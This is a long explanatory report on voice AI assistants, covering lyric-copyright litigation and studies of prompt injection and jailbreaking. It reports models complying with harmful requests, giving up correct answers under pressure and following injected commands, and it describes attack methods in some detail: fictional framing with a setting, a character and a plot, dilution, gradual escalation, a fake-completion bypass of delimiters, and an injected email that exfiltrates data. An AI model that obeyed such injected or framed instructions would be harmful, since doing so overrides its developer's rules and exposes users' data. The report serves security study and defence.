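The remaining dispute is mostly about fair use, the American rule that lets people use protected work without permission in some circumstances. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on its market. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Anthropic argued that training on lyrics leads to new and transformative content. The publishers replied that Claude produces lyrics that compete with human songwriters, and that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for such lyrics in six months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair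 use’ defence* reports that Lee questioned the claim of market harm and did not rule.

Lee seemed willing to accept that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing at the end of the month, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. These categories also matter for singing, because an assistant might sing a new song, a mixture of old ones, or an existing song word for word, and a judge could well approve the new song while objecting to the copy.

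The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes three other American rulings. Two California decisions from June 2025 favoured AI developers on different grounds, and an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a legal-research company, in September 2026. The appeals court noted that ROSS's tool could not generate new text, which distinguishes it from a chatbot. All three decisions concern training on written material, and none settles whether an assistant may recite a song.

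More lyrics cases are under way. The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, over more than 20,000 songs that they say Anthropic obtained from pirate libraries. On 4 November a judge dismissed claims over those songs but let the publishers amend them (Atkins, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, 2026). Owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic on 23 October. They want the court to have unauthorised copies impounded or destroyed, including any in the model's parameters (Fox Rothschild, *All Shook Up*, 2026). That request is consistent with the Munich court's view that a model can contain a copy.

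### Who makes the copy when a user gets round the rules?

Anthropic says that Claude has features to protect copyright and that the company is not at fault when a user finds a workaround, which would include a jailbreak. In a court filing quoted by Robinson, it argues that when a system makes a copy only at the user's command, the operator "does not engage in volitional conduct", but the user does. By this argument, Pliny would be responsible for the copy made when ChatGPT performed "WAP".

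The argument has become more important because the publishers dropped their claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by others, and their remaining infringement claim requires Anthropic to have done the copying itself. But it fits some outputs much better than others. A user who spends an hour defeating a refusal has clearly chosen the result. The investigator who asked for a song about Buddy Holly did not name a song, so the choice of "American Pie" is harder to attribute to the request. The same difficulty would arise if the assistant in Smith's video began singing without a request.

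The Munich court placed the duty to prevent infringement on the provider, so a developer that operates in Germany has to prevent further copies. In the United States, a developer can argue that anyone who obtained a copy had to work around a safeguard. A developer that operates in both countries therefore has two reasons to keep its restrictions, even though users can sometimes defeat them.

### The written rules in 2026

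OpenAI's Model Spec contains its general rule on copyrighted output. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, lists "Respect creators and their rights" among the rules. The assistant must respect intellectual property while still trying to be helpful, and one example is a request for a song's lyrics. In a later commentary, thezvi accepts that providing the lyrics of a named song goes too far, but finds it harder to decide how much description the assistant may give instead.

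The October 2025 version also covers material that users supply. OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or reformat such material, even if the result would ordinarily count as restricted or sensitive content. The assistant should assume that the user has the right to provide the material. It should not add disallowed material of its own, and it may not use a title to retrieve disallowed content.

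This exception leaves OpenAI's other policies in force, so it may not extend to copyrighted lyrics. If it does, it more clearly covers a user who reads out a verse and asks for a German translation than one who gives the title and asks for the verse. A request to sing the verse back would be harder to classify, because the user would supply the words but the model would supply the tune. The experiment with YuE suggests that exact words can be enough to reproduce the original tune.

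OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and how the assistant describes its own capabilities. None involves creators' rights, so the rule on lyrics has probably stayed the same.

The rules specific to voice are less extensive than in 2024. The system card for GPT-Live has no entry on music, singing or copyright. OpenAI reports that testers examined impersonation and voice cloning with the system-level safeguards switched off, and found that the model complied with policy by default. OpenAI also said in its launch announcement that GPT-Live uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating a real person. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has also put an inaudible watermark, SynthID, in supported audio from GPT-Live. The watermark can help establish that a recording of singing came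 from the assistant, but it doesn't prevent the singing or identify the song.

For GPT-Live, the safeguards against voice imitation apply to a request to sound like Paul McCartney, and the general rule on creators' rights applies to the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby". Nothing in the system card or the launch announcement is a reason to refuse a request for "Greensleeves", although OpenAI could forbid it in an unpublished system prompt.

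## Is this the same thing as prompt injection in text?

Ars Technica's *Man tricks OpenAI’s voice bot into duet of The Beatles’ “Eleanor Rigby”* (2024) classed Smith's duet as a form of prompt injection, which it defined as convincing an AI model to produce output that goes against its system instructions. Willison, who popularized the term, uses it more narrowly and calls many of the tricks users play on chatbots "jailbreaks". The distinction matters in practice because a developer worried about jailbreaks defends the model against its user, whereas one worried about prompt injection often has to defend the user against a third party.

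### How the term came to have two meanings

A Twitter user wrote about a possible "prompt-injection attack" in May 2022, as Willison (2025) acknowledged. The name caught on after Willison (2022) proposed it independently that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He was writing about a trick by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the translation task and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt.

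Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting whatever the user typed into a template. Someone who types part of a command where the program expects a name can make the database delete its records.

By March 2024 many people were using Willison's term "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, and he tried to separate the two in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts. He says prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it works because the application joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt that its developer wrote. Jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters built into the model. He doesn't count an attack as prompt injection if nothing joins trusted text to untrusted text. In a later post, *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) partly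 blamed the name for the confusion, because people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that it meant injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

Two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list of the main risks for language models and MITRE ATLAS, support the broader usage by classifying jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also call jailbreaks a typical form of direct prompt injection in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Jailbreaks and other prompt injections both use crafted input to change what the model does, so a single category is simpler.

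Some companies use the term more narrowly than Willison does. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described prompt injection as attackers hiding malicious instructions in websites, emails or other sources. That description would exclude a user who types such instructions into a translation app, which was one of Willison's first examples.

The singing case is closer to Willison's definition than his complaint about the term might suggest. OpenAI banned singing in the system prompt, and the model received that prompt and Smith's performance as one input. Willison concedes that many restrictions in chat products work this way and are therefore vulnerable to prompt injection, and that people can sometimes use prompt injection to jailbreak a model. *Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024), a blog post by a researcher who had worked on jailbreak defences,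 treats prompt injection as a technique and jailbreaking as one of the goals it can serve, so by that account an attack can be both.

Smith's duet is still an awkward example, because it may not have contained an injected instruction. "I wasn't even asking it to sing along," he told Ars Technica. Ars Technica's definition covers the duet anyway, since it depends only on whether the output violated the system prompt. If prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that its developer did not authorise, the duet is a borderline case at best. The journalists' own "Happy Birthday", which took "some coaxing", fits that definition better.

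### Four cases

| Case | Who supplies the words | Whose rule it breaks | Whom it can harm | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The singing game | The user | The developer's, in the system prompt | The owner of the song, if it is under copyright, and the developer | Jailbreak; also prompt injection in the broad sense |
| A forbidden question told as a story | The user | The developer's, mainly in the model's training | Anyone the user harms with the answer | Jailbreak; prompt injection only in the broad sense |
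| A command hidden in a podcast | Whoever made or altered the podcast | The developer's rule against obeying such content; it also overrides the user's request | The user | Indirect prompt injection |
| A message that the assistant reads aloud, with a command in it | The sender | The same as for the podcast | The user, and other people whose data the assistant can reach | Indirect prompt injection |

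The forbidden question is the clearest jailbreak of the four because it needs no system prompt. Willison points out that Llama 2, an older Meta model, was very resistant to harmful requests even without one. A user who gets past that resistance has defeated the model's training, since there is no trusted text to override.

In the podcast and message cases, the words of the command may be harmless. Willison's example is an email that tells an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger. This is an attack only because the command didn't come from the user, who could legitimately give the same order. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects would miss it. Willison therefore warns developers against buying a "prompt injection" detector that its vendor trained on jailbreaks. Such a detector might block a request for a weapon recipe disguised as a family memory but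 let the email through.

The damage an injected command can do depends on what the assistant can access. Making a translation app talk like a pirate is a nuisance, but an assistant with access to email can leak private messages, and one that can also act on the user's accounts can do worse. This is the best argument for distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking, and it has become stronger as voice assistants have gained tools. It is much weaker for an assistant that can only talk, because both kinds of attack can then only produce unwanted speech.

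### Why the model can't simply tell instructions from material

All four cases depend on the same weakness, which is that the model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. Database programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as part of the command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one field for instructions and another for material. One GPT-3 model already had two such fields, but instructions in the material field could still take control of it. By April 2023 he considered a real separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

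The difficulty is in how a model receives its input. Software converts everything into tokens and puts them in one sequence, and the model calculates the probability of each next token from all of them together:

P(next token | s, u, d)

Here s is the system prompt, u is what the user has said, and d is third-party material such as an email or a recording. When a database query keeps the command separate from the data, the data can't change which command runs. The equivalent for a language model would be for s and u alone to determine the task, but nothing in the model's computation enforces this. Training can make it likely when d resembles the training examples, but an attacker can look for material that doesn't.

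Developers have tried to mark the boundary within the sequence. Goodside proposed putting the text for translation in formal quotation marks, and another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, soon got past them. In 2023 a training course that OpenAI produced with DeepLearning.AI recommended enclosing untrusted text between special characters. Willison defeated this without using the special characters, by writing text that made it look as though the model had already finished its summary and then adding a new request. The markers were still there, but the model continued the text in the way that seemed most likely, which was to do the next task.

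The weakness can show up without an attacker. Willison describes a chatbot that answered questions from the documentation for his software, which included a sample prompt telling a model to play a witty gerbil. When someone asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot retrieved that passage and answered as a gerbil.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be, because language models do not distinguish between data and instructions.

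### A trained order of authority

Even if a model has to receive everything in one sequence, a developer can train it to give some parts more weight. In a 2024 paper on the "instruction hierarchy", OpenAI researchers trained a model on conflicts between instructions from different sources. The developer's instructions outranked the user's, and both outranked anything in a web page or another tool's output. The model learned to follow lower-ranking instructions when they were compatible with higher-ranking ones and to ignore them otherwise.

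The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec applies the same idea to the company's products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy in the Model Spec also has an authority level. Neither users nor developers can override a small set of hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. For example, a user can normally override the default against abuse by asking the assistant to roast them.

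Third-party material has no authority by default. Under the first Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model was to treat instructions in quoted text, file attachments, tool outputs and "multimodal data" as information only. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) groups malicious instructions on a website with simple misunderstandings, such as deleting every file when the user asked for a tidy desktop. In both cases the assistant pursues a goal the user didn't set. This grouping is closer to Willison's view than to the catalogues that classify jailbreaking and injection together.

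Under the chain of command, the developer should prevail in the singing game, but the evidence is mixed on how well models follow this order of priority in practice.

OpenAI has tested its models against the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. OpenAI reports that respect for the chain of command in particular has improved. These figures can't be converted into attack success rates, since the test also covers things like tone and personality. They suggest that the model family behind the 2024 voice mode followed written rules less consistently than its successors.

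Results are much worse for deliberate attacks. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, letting attackers adapt to each one over many attempts. Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in a separate data field, an approach closely related to the instruction hierarchy. Fixed attacks succeeded against SecAlign 5 percent of the time and adaptive ones 96 percent. For StruQ the figures were 62 and 100 percent. The researchers did not test the chain of command in a current OpenAI product, which also has monitoring and other safeguards around it, but their results are good reason to distrust any low attack success rate measured with a fixed list of attacks.

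*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why training falls short. Chat models receive tags that mark each passage as the system prompt, the user's words, the model's private reasoning and so on. In ordinary training data, the tags always go with a matching style. User text tends to look like questions, and reasoning looks like analysis. A model could therefore learn to rely on the style and make little use of the tag.

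To separate the effect of the tag from that of the style, they took ordinary web text, which has none of these styles, and wrapped identical passages in each of five tags. They used these passages to build a probe, which measures from the model's internal state which speaker the model attributes a passage to. When the tag and style of a text disagreed, the attribution depended more on the style than on the tag. Text that a user had written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered internally as reasoning, and the model trusted it accordingly.

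Willison, in *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, reports that rewording the attacks so that they no longer imitated the expected style cut their average success rate from 61 to 10 percent, although a human reader would find the two versions equivalent. An order of authority is of little use if the model misjudges who is speaking, and better training on the order itself would not fix that. The paper therefore predicts that defenders will have to keep blocking attacks one by one until models can perceive roles properly.

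### What sound changes

Speech gives the developer fewer boundaries to work with than typed text does, and models don't reliably respect even the typed ones. Suppose the person in the kitchen receives a puzzling message and reads it aloud to ask what it means. In a text chat, they could paste it between quotation marks. In speech, the sender's words arrive in the user's voice, and perhaps only a pause or a change of tone marks where they begin and end. A cascade loses most of these cues in transcription, while a speech-to-speech model receives them but has to infer from them which words are the user's.

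The 2024 rule about multimodal data makes sense for a recording that the user uploads for a summary, but if it applied to all sound, it would also strip the user's spoken requests of their authority. Chen and colleagues observe that the audio in a voice chat may contain the user's instruction, material to be analyzed, or both. Their AudioHijack attack exploits this by tampering only with the material to be analyzed.

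Even the parts of a cascade that only convert between sound and text, if built on language models, can confuse the words they should convert with instructions to follow. According to Jeff Harris of OpenAI, an earlier audio model, when told to speak the question "What is the capital of Italy", would often say "Rome". OpenAI trained a later text-to-speech model to read scripts more faithfully, but it also accepts stage directions inside the script. When Willison tried a direction to whisper, the model sometimes followed it and sometimes read part of it aloud. He also worries that a transcription model might leave out spoken words that look like an instruction. If that happened in a voice assistant, a safety check on the transcript would miss the words that most needed checking.

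Speech also makes it harder to identify "the user". A typed message normally comes from whoever is logged in. A microphone picks up guests, children, colleagues in a meeting and the radio, and the chain of command has no separate rank for each of them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that between instructions of the same rank, explicit ones beat implicit ones and later ones beat earlier ones. That works well when one person changes their mind, but if the assistant treats everyone in the room as the user, whoever spoke last can override the others.

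An assistant could avoid this by learning its owner's voice and giving other voices less authority. That would require comparing speakers, which comes close to the voice identification that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse, although an assistant can recognise that a voice has changed without knowing whose it is. But recordings and synthetic voices can imitate an owner, so a familiar voice would be weak proof of authority. It is also unclear whether sound produces its own version of role confusion. Ye and colleagues tested text, and a speech version of their experiment would put the same words in different voices and measure who the model treats as the speaker.

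Finally, the user can't look back at what was said during the conversation. Someone whose email assistant behaves oddly can open the email and find the strange instruction. With a podcast or a voice in the next room, they may have nothing to inspect except an imperfect transcript. Some safeguards for text agents also depend on the user looking at a screen, which someone talking to an assistant while cooking may not be doing. For example, OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "Watch Mode" that is meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user switches to another tab, although it didn't appear to do so when Willison tried it on two sites. A voice assistant can ask for confirmation aloud before it sends a message, but the user then has to judge the action from the assistant's own description, which the injected command may already have influenced.

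## Which conversational tactics work on voice assistants, and how often?

*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, May 2024) was an early study of how often jailbreaks work on ChatGPT's voice mode. Its figures are now out of date, but later studies have kept returning to the tactic it recommended, telling the assistant a story.

### The first measurement

Shen and colleagues chose 30 questions, five each on illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy. A laptop read each question aloud in a synthetic voice to a phone running the ChatGPT app, and two of the researchers judged the answers. When they asked the questions plainly, the assistant answered 7 of the 30, or 23.3 percent.

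They then tried five jailbreak texts that had worked well on older models in written chat. Combined with the questions and read aloud, these succeeded in only 3.3 percent of attempts, about 5 in 150, which was less often than asking the questions directly.

Long written prompts are poorly suited to speech. The five prompts averaged 422 words and took 171 seconds to read aloud. The assistant could mistake a pause between sentences for the end of the turn. In one test, it replied to the opening line and missed the forbidden question that followed.

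The length of the jailbreak texts was one problem, and another was probably that some safeguard recognised the texts themselves. Most of them drew a short refusal even when the researchers attached a harmless question, such as what one plus one makes. All five had circulated publicly, so the 3.3 percent may be a poor guide to how a new text of the same length would do.

Fictional framing succeeded in 77.8 percent of attempts. The stories were about 25 words long and took about eight seconds to say. Each had a setting (an imaginary world, with an assurance that nothing in it was real), a character for the assistant to play, and a plot, which was the forbidden question reworded as a statement. The stories succeeded a little more than three times as often as plain questions. The paper mainly compares them with read-aloud texts, which had a 3.3 percent success rate, but plain questions are a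 fairer baseline because anyone can ask them.

Success rates ranged from 93 percent for fraud to 47 percent for pornography. They also depended on what the researchers counted as an answer. For example, a stricter evaluator might not have counted one of the published successes, a bank robbery plan about as specific as a film plot.

To find out which parts of the story mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from one of their three stories:

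| Version of the story | Questions answered, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Setting, character and plot, over two turns | 22 |
| The same in a single turn | 18 |
| Without the assurance that it was harmless | 16 |
| Without the character | 14 |
| Plot only | 9 |

The gap between the full story and the bare plot is too large to attribute to chance. The smaller gaps are less certain. Splitting the story over two turns got four more questions answered, but even if no question moved the other way, a result that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. In Chinese, the same story again got 22 answers, compared with 9 for plain questions. In what the paper calls foreshadowing, the user first asks a milder question on the same subject. This raised success on pornography from 40 to 60 percent, a difference of one answer out of five questions.

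### Which voice system was it?

Shen and colleagues describe their target as a model that interprets tone and emotion directly from sound. But Advanced Voice Mode first reached users on 30 July 2024, two months after the paper. In May, the ChatGPT app's voice mode was most likely still the older cascade, with GPT-4o as the language model between speech recognition and speech synthesis.

One result fits that reading. The researchers asked the plain questions in three synthetic voices (neutral, female and male), and on each topic the success rate was the same for all three. If the model received only a transcript, the voice could not have made a difference. This isn't proof, since a speech-to-speech model might also respond the same way to all three voices.

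If the system was a cascade, the 77.8 percent mostly measures how GPT-4o handled short stories in text. Speech still mattered in practice, because it ruled out prompts that take three minutes to say. The study can't show whether a model that processes sound directly is easier or harder to persuade.

### Three tactics on ten open models

Feng and colleagues' 2026 comparison avoids this uncertainty because they ran the models themselves and gave them only audio. They used another language model to rewrite each of their 100 harmful requests in three ways, and a synthetic voice read the rewritten requests aloud.

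The person in the kitchen who wants the assistant to identify a broadcaster from their voice could try any of the three tactics. With a **spoken jailbreak text**, the user openly challenges the assistant's rules, for instance by claiming they no longer apply or forbidding it to refuse. With **narrative framing**, the user asks the assistant to play a character, such as someone in a radio drama who knows every voice, and to stay in character. With **dilution**, the user puts the request in the middle of a list of harmless ones, for instance between questions about the weather and a soup recipe.

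| Tactic | Average success, ten models | Average without Voxtral | Lowest and highest model | Length of the recording | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1% | 5.8% | 0% to 22% | 6 s | 3.3 s |
| Spoken jailbreak text | 17.6% | 7.0% | 0% to 74% | 23 s | 10.7 s |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 26.9% | 5% to 86% | 25 s | 11.9 s |
| Dilution | 16.5% | 10.1% | 1% to 45% | 26 s | 11.2 s |

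The third column leaves out Mistral's two Voxtral models, which were by far the easiest to attack with words. Without them, spoken jailbreak texts worked hardly more often than plain requests. This agrees with the 2024 finding, even though these texts were newly written and short, and no turn detector could cut them off. Narrative framing still worked more than four times as often as plain requests.

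A likely reason is that a spoken jailbreak text resembles what developers train models to refuse. It states the harmful request openly and surrounds it with phrases few ordinary users would say. A role-play looks like a legitimate creative task, and training rewards models for doing those well. Feng and colleagues suggest that a plausible story exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions. The recordings for all three tactics were about equally long, so length can't explain the difference.

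Dilution is supposed to make the harmful part a small share of the input, so that the model or a filter gives it less weight. But the model still has to give a harmful answer to that item, and it can refuse to do so while answering the rest of the list. The evaluator in this study counted such a reply as safe.

No tactic worked well on every model. Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 answered 22 percent of plain requests but only 5 percent of those framed as stories. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni answered none of the plain requests but 45 percent of those framed as stories, so a developer who tested it only with plain requests would have missed this weakness.

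The processing times cover rewriting the request, synthesising the speech, running the model and judging the reply on the researchers' own hardware. They exclude playing the recording, so an attack on a live assistant would take longer. Dividing processing time by success rate gives the average time per harmful answer, which is about 32 seconds for narrative framing, 47 for plain requests, 61 for spoken jailbreak texts and 68 for dilution. Spoken jailbreak texts and dilution are therefore slower than asking plainly. But asking plainly is enough only for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer, because it works only on requests the models don't refuse.

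Varying the accent, emotion and language of a request over 20 attempts succeeded slightly more often than narrative framing but took six times as long.

### Harmless questions on either side

Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher success rate for a form of dilution in *'Do as I say not as I do'*. They sent recordings to Google's Gemini through its developer interface, placing each forbidden question between harmless ones. Across 2,100 prompts on seven topics, the average success rate was 81 percent, with rates for individual topics ranging from 67 to 93 percent. They also found that Gemini generally resisted forbidden questions asked alone.

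The gap between 81 percent and the 16.5 percent for dilution on open models probably has several causes. Chiu and colleagues set their questions in a fictional story, so their attack combines dilution with narrative framing, and the story may account for most of its success. Their topics included misinformation and evading safety filters, where an answer may be easier to get than instructions for a crime. They also used a language model to help decide which replies broke Google's policy, which would raise the rate if the model was too lenient. The result is decent evidence that the combination worked on Gemini in early 2025, but it doesn't show how much the harmless questions contributed.

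### Attacks over several turns

Voice conversations usually have many turns, so a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually. The best-known method, Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and makes each later one slightly more harmful. The model's earlier answers become part of its input, so the next request goes only a little beyond what it has already produced. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, lists a similar method that relies on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which a model that has complied with a small request becomes more likely to comply with a larger one.

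Most of the evidence concerns text. *Automating Deception* (2025) found that including the earlier conversation raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT models. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that success increased with the number of turns. However, it grouped conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so the longer ones may already have been selected for success.

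Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, come closer to voice. MUSE is a platform that runs attacks on models that accept several kinds of input and records every turn. One language model plays the attacker and has up to ten turns to reach each of 200 harmful goals, and another judges the replies. The table gives the share of goals for which the target fully complied when the attacker used only text:

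| Target | One direct request | Gradual escalation | Pressure from the first turn | Repeated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 13% | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 28% | 27% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5% | 50% | 31% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 27% | 9% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.5% | 20% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2% | 34% | 25% | 82% |

In the pressure attack, the attacker claims authority and urgency. In PAIR, a method of repeated rewriting, the attacker sends a single request, sees how a judge scores the reply, then rewrites the request and sends it again. The target has no memory of earlier attempts, so this isn't a conversation. PAIR beat both conversational methods on every model tested.

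Some of the apparent effect of conversation may therefore come from repeated attempts. A direct request succeeded 3.1 percent of the time on average. At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 27 percent of cases, close to the 28.5 percent that gradual escalation reached. Real repetitions would do somewhat worse than independent ones, so escalation probably does add something. Measuring how much would have required repeating the direct request ten times as well.

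The rates also depend on the attacker. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacking model, on a subset of 50 goals, the success rate of gradual escalation rose from 25 to 69 percent. The judging is also uncertain. Human labelers agreed with only 58 percent of the judge's verdicts of full compliance, and the main difficulty was telling full answers from partial ones. If partial answers count as successes, gradual escalation succeeded in about 73 percent of runs.

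A person could carry out most of this aloud. Successful escalations reached full compliance in only about six or seven turns on average. But when a target refuses, the attacking program can retry the same turn with a different approach, without advancing the conversation. Someone speaking to an assistant can rephrase, but the refusal usually stays in the conversation and may make another refusal more likely.

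Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the medium by rerunning the two conversational attacks, switching the type of input from turn to turn. Four of the six models accepted audio, so some of their turns arrived as synthetic speech and others as text, images or video. Switching did not reliably increase success on any model. The only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons was a drop in success on GPT-4o, which received only text and images in this experiment.

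No run was entirely spoken, so the experiment is a limited guide to voice conversations. Feng and colleagues cite MUSE as having adapted PAIR to audio, but the current version of the MUSE paper has no PAIR variant that switches to audio. These studies largely do not measure how well a ten-turn spoken attack works on a speech-to-speech model.

### Insisting that the assistant is wrong

Another tactic is to confidently but falsely tell the assistant that it has made a mistake. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this gaslighting in *Benchmarking Gaslighting Attacks Against Speech Large Language Models*. They tested whether models keep a correct answer about a recording when the user responds with anger, sarcasm, polite doubt, distraction or an appeal to an expert.

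Wu and colleagues first asked each model a multiple-choice question about a recording, such as which emotion a speaker was expressing. If the model answered correctly, they sent one follow-up message disputing the answer. They report that accuracy fell by an average of 24.3 percent across five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and the audio version of GPT-4o. Their results for individual models average to a larger fall, about 33 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell least, and its largest drop came when the user claimed that a professor had given a different answer.

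Feng and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that prolonged deception can progressively erode a model's alignment (its trained tendency to behave as its developer intends), but the experiment doesn't show that. The pressure lasted for only one typed message, and the models gave wrong answers without breaking any rule. Some of the messages also explicitly asked for a different option, so a model could have switched to comply without changing its estimate of the right answer.

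Abandoning a correct refusal under pressure is different from abandoning a correct answer, and developers train specifically for refusal. A model that does one might also do the other, but the pressure attack in MUSE tests refusals more directly. The attack got full compliance from Qwen2.5-Omni for 72 percent of goals and never from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so susceptibility to insistence seems to depend heavily on the model.

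### Does a humanlike voice make an assistant easier to persuade?

Inspired by the humanlike manner of ChatGPT's voice mode, Shen and colleagues proposed treating the assistant as a human communicator and persuading it with fiction. Their stories succeeded, but they didn't test whether the humanlike voice made the assistant persuadable. They varied the voice that asked the questions but not the assistant's voice, and they didn't type the same stories into a text chat for comparison.

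Later results give the idea little support. Narrative framing worked best on Voxtral, which takes in speech but answers in text, so the tactic can't require a humanlike voice. Speaking a plain request instead of typing it also made little difference to refusals. In MUSE, the four models that accepted audio refused 93 to 99 percent of single spoken requests and 92 to 99 percent of the same requests in text. Role-play persuasion was also an established attack on text chatbots before 2024.

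A humanlike voice could still matter in two ways. A developer who wants lively conversation may train the assistant to play along, which could weaken its refusals regardless of how it sounds. Users may also talk longer, or try persuasion when they otherwise wouldn't, because the voice makes the assistant seem like a person. An experiment that plays recordings to a model and counts the answers would not detect either effect.

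Such an effect would be easiest to find in the commercial apps, which are also the systems most people talk to. But the 2025 and 2026 studies by Chiu, Wang, Wu and their colleagues tested commercial models through developer interfaces, and Feng and colleagues tested only open models. None of these studies measured attacks on GPT-Live or Gemini Live as users get them, with the company's system prompt, filters and real-time conversation. A filter could block an answer that the model alone would give, and a playful system prompt could make an attack framed as a story more effective, so success rates in the apps may be lower or higher than in the studies.

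## Does the way a request is spoken change whether it is refused?

An assistant that refuses a forbidden request sometimes answers the same request spoken differently, even when it is made in plain words with no game or story around it. The speaker might use German instead of English, sound angry instead of calm, or talk from across an echoing room instead of close to the microphone. A human listener would recognise the same request each time. How often the assistant's response changes depends heavily on the model.

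### Do refusals learned in text carry over?

Speaking a plain request in a clear voice, rather than writing it, makes little difference to whether it is refused. OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4o gave safe answers almost as often in speech as in writing. The model also avoided needless refusals about as often, in 82 percent of spoken cases and 81 percent of written ones.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for plain requests in *The Alignment Curse*, then tested jailbreaks. They rewrote 100 harmful requests using three methods developed for text chatbots and gave them to five models, both typed and read aloud by a synthetic voice. PAP rephrases a request using persuasion techniques, AutoDAN-Turbo searches automatically for strategies that work, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside a heavily formatted text. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies on a scale from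 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more specific and convincing harmful answer.

| Request | Typed, five models | Spoken, five models | Typed, GPT-4o | Spoken, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The models' refusals carried over from text to speech, and so did most of their weaknesses to jailbreaks. On GPT-4o, persuasion worked about as well in speech as in writing. The ReNeLLM attack's average score fell by more than a third, probably because its formatting is lost when the prompt is read aloud.

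Differences in the jailbreak texts may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that spoken jailbreaks worked barely better than plain requests on eight of ten open models. The texts in that comparison openly challenged the assistant's rules, whereas Chen and colleagues used texts from methods that already scored highly in writing. Reading a jailbreak text aloud seems to preserve much of its effectiveness without increasing it.

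Chen and colleagues also retested the short stories that had got ChatGPT's voice mode to answer 77.8 percent of forbidden questions in May 2024. On a June 2025 version of GPT-4o's audio model, the stories scored 0.06, no higher than plain typed requests. The two studies measured success differently, but the drop is large enough to suggest this tactic had stopped working on GPT-4o.

Text jailbreaks can also work when they are spoken to a different model. Chen and colleagues selected jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen3-Omni, an open model, and played spoken versions to four other models. The persuasive jailbreaks averaged 0.71 overall and 0.81 on GPT-4o. An attacker could therefore prepare jailbreaks on a freely available model and then speak them to one that accepts only sound. However, the models received the recordings as clean files, so the experiment left out the interruptions and extra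 filters of a live assistant.

### Why text and speech share their weaknesses

An audio-language model converts sound into the same kind of internal numbers that it uses for text, and developers train it to give a spoken sentence and its written form similar representations. Chen and colleagues call the unwanted side of this the "alignment curse" (here alignment means the match between text and audio, not the model's good behaviour). If the two representations are close enough, the replies must be similar too:

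|P_audio(unsafe) − P_text(unsafe)| ≤ √(δ/2)

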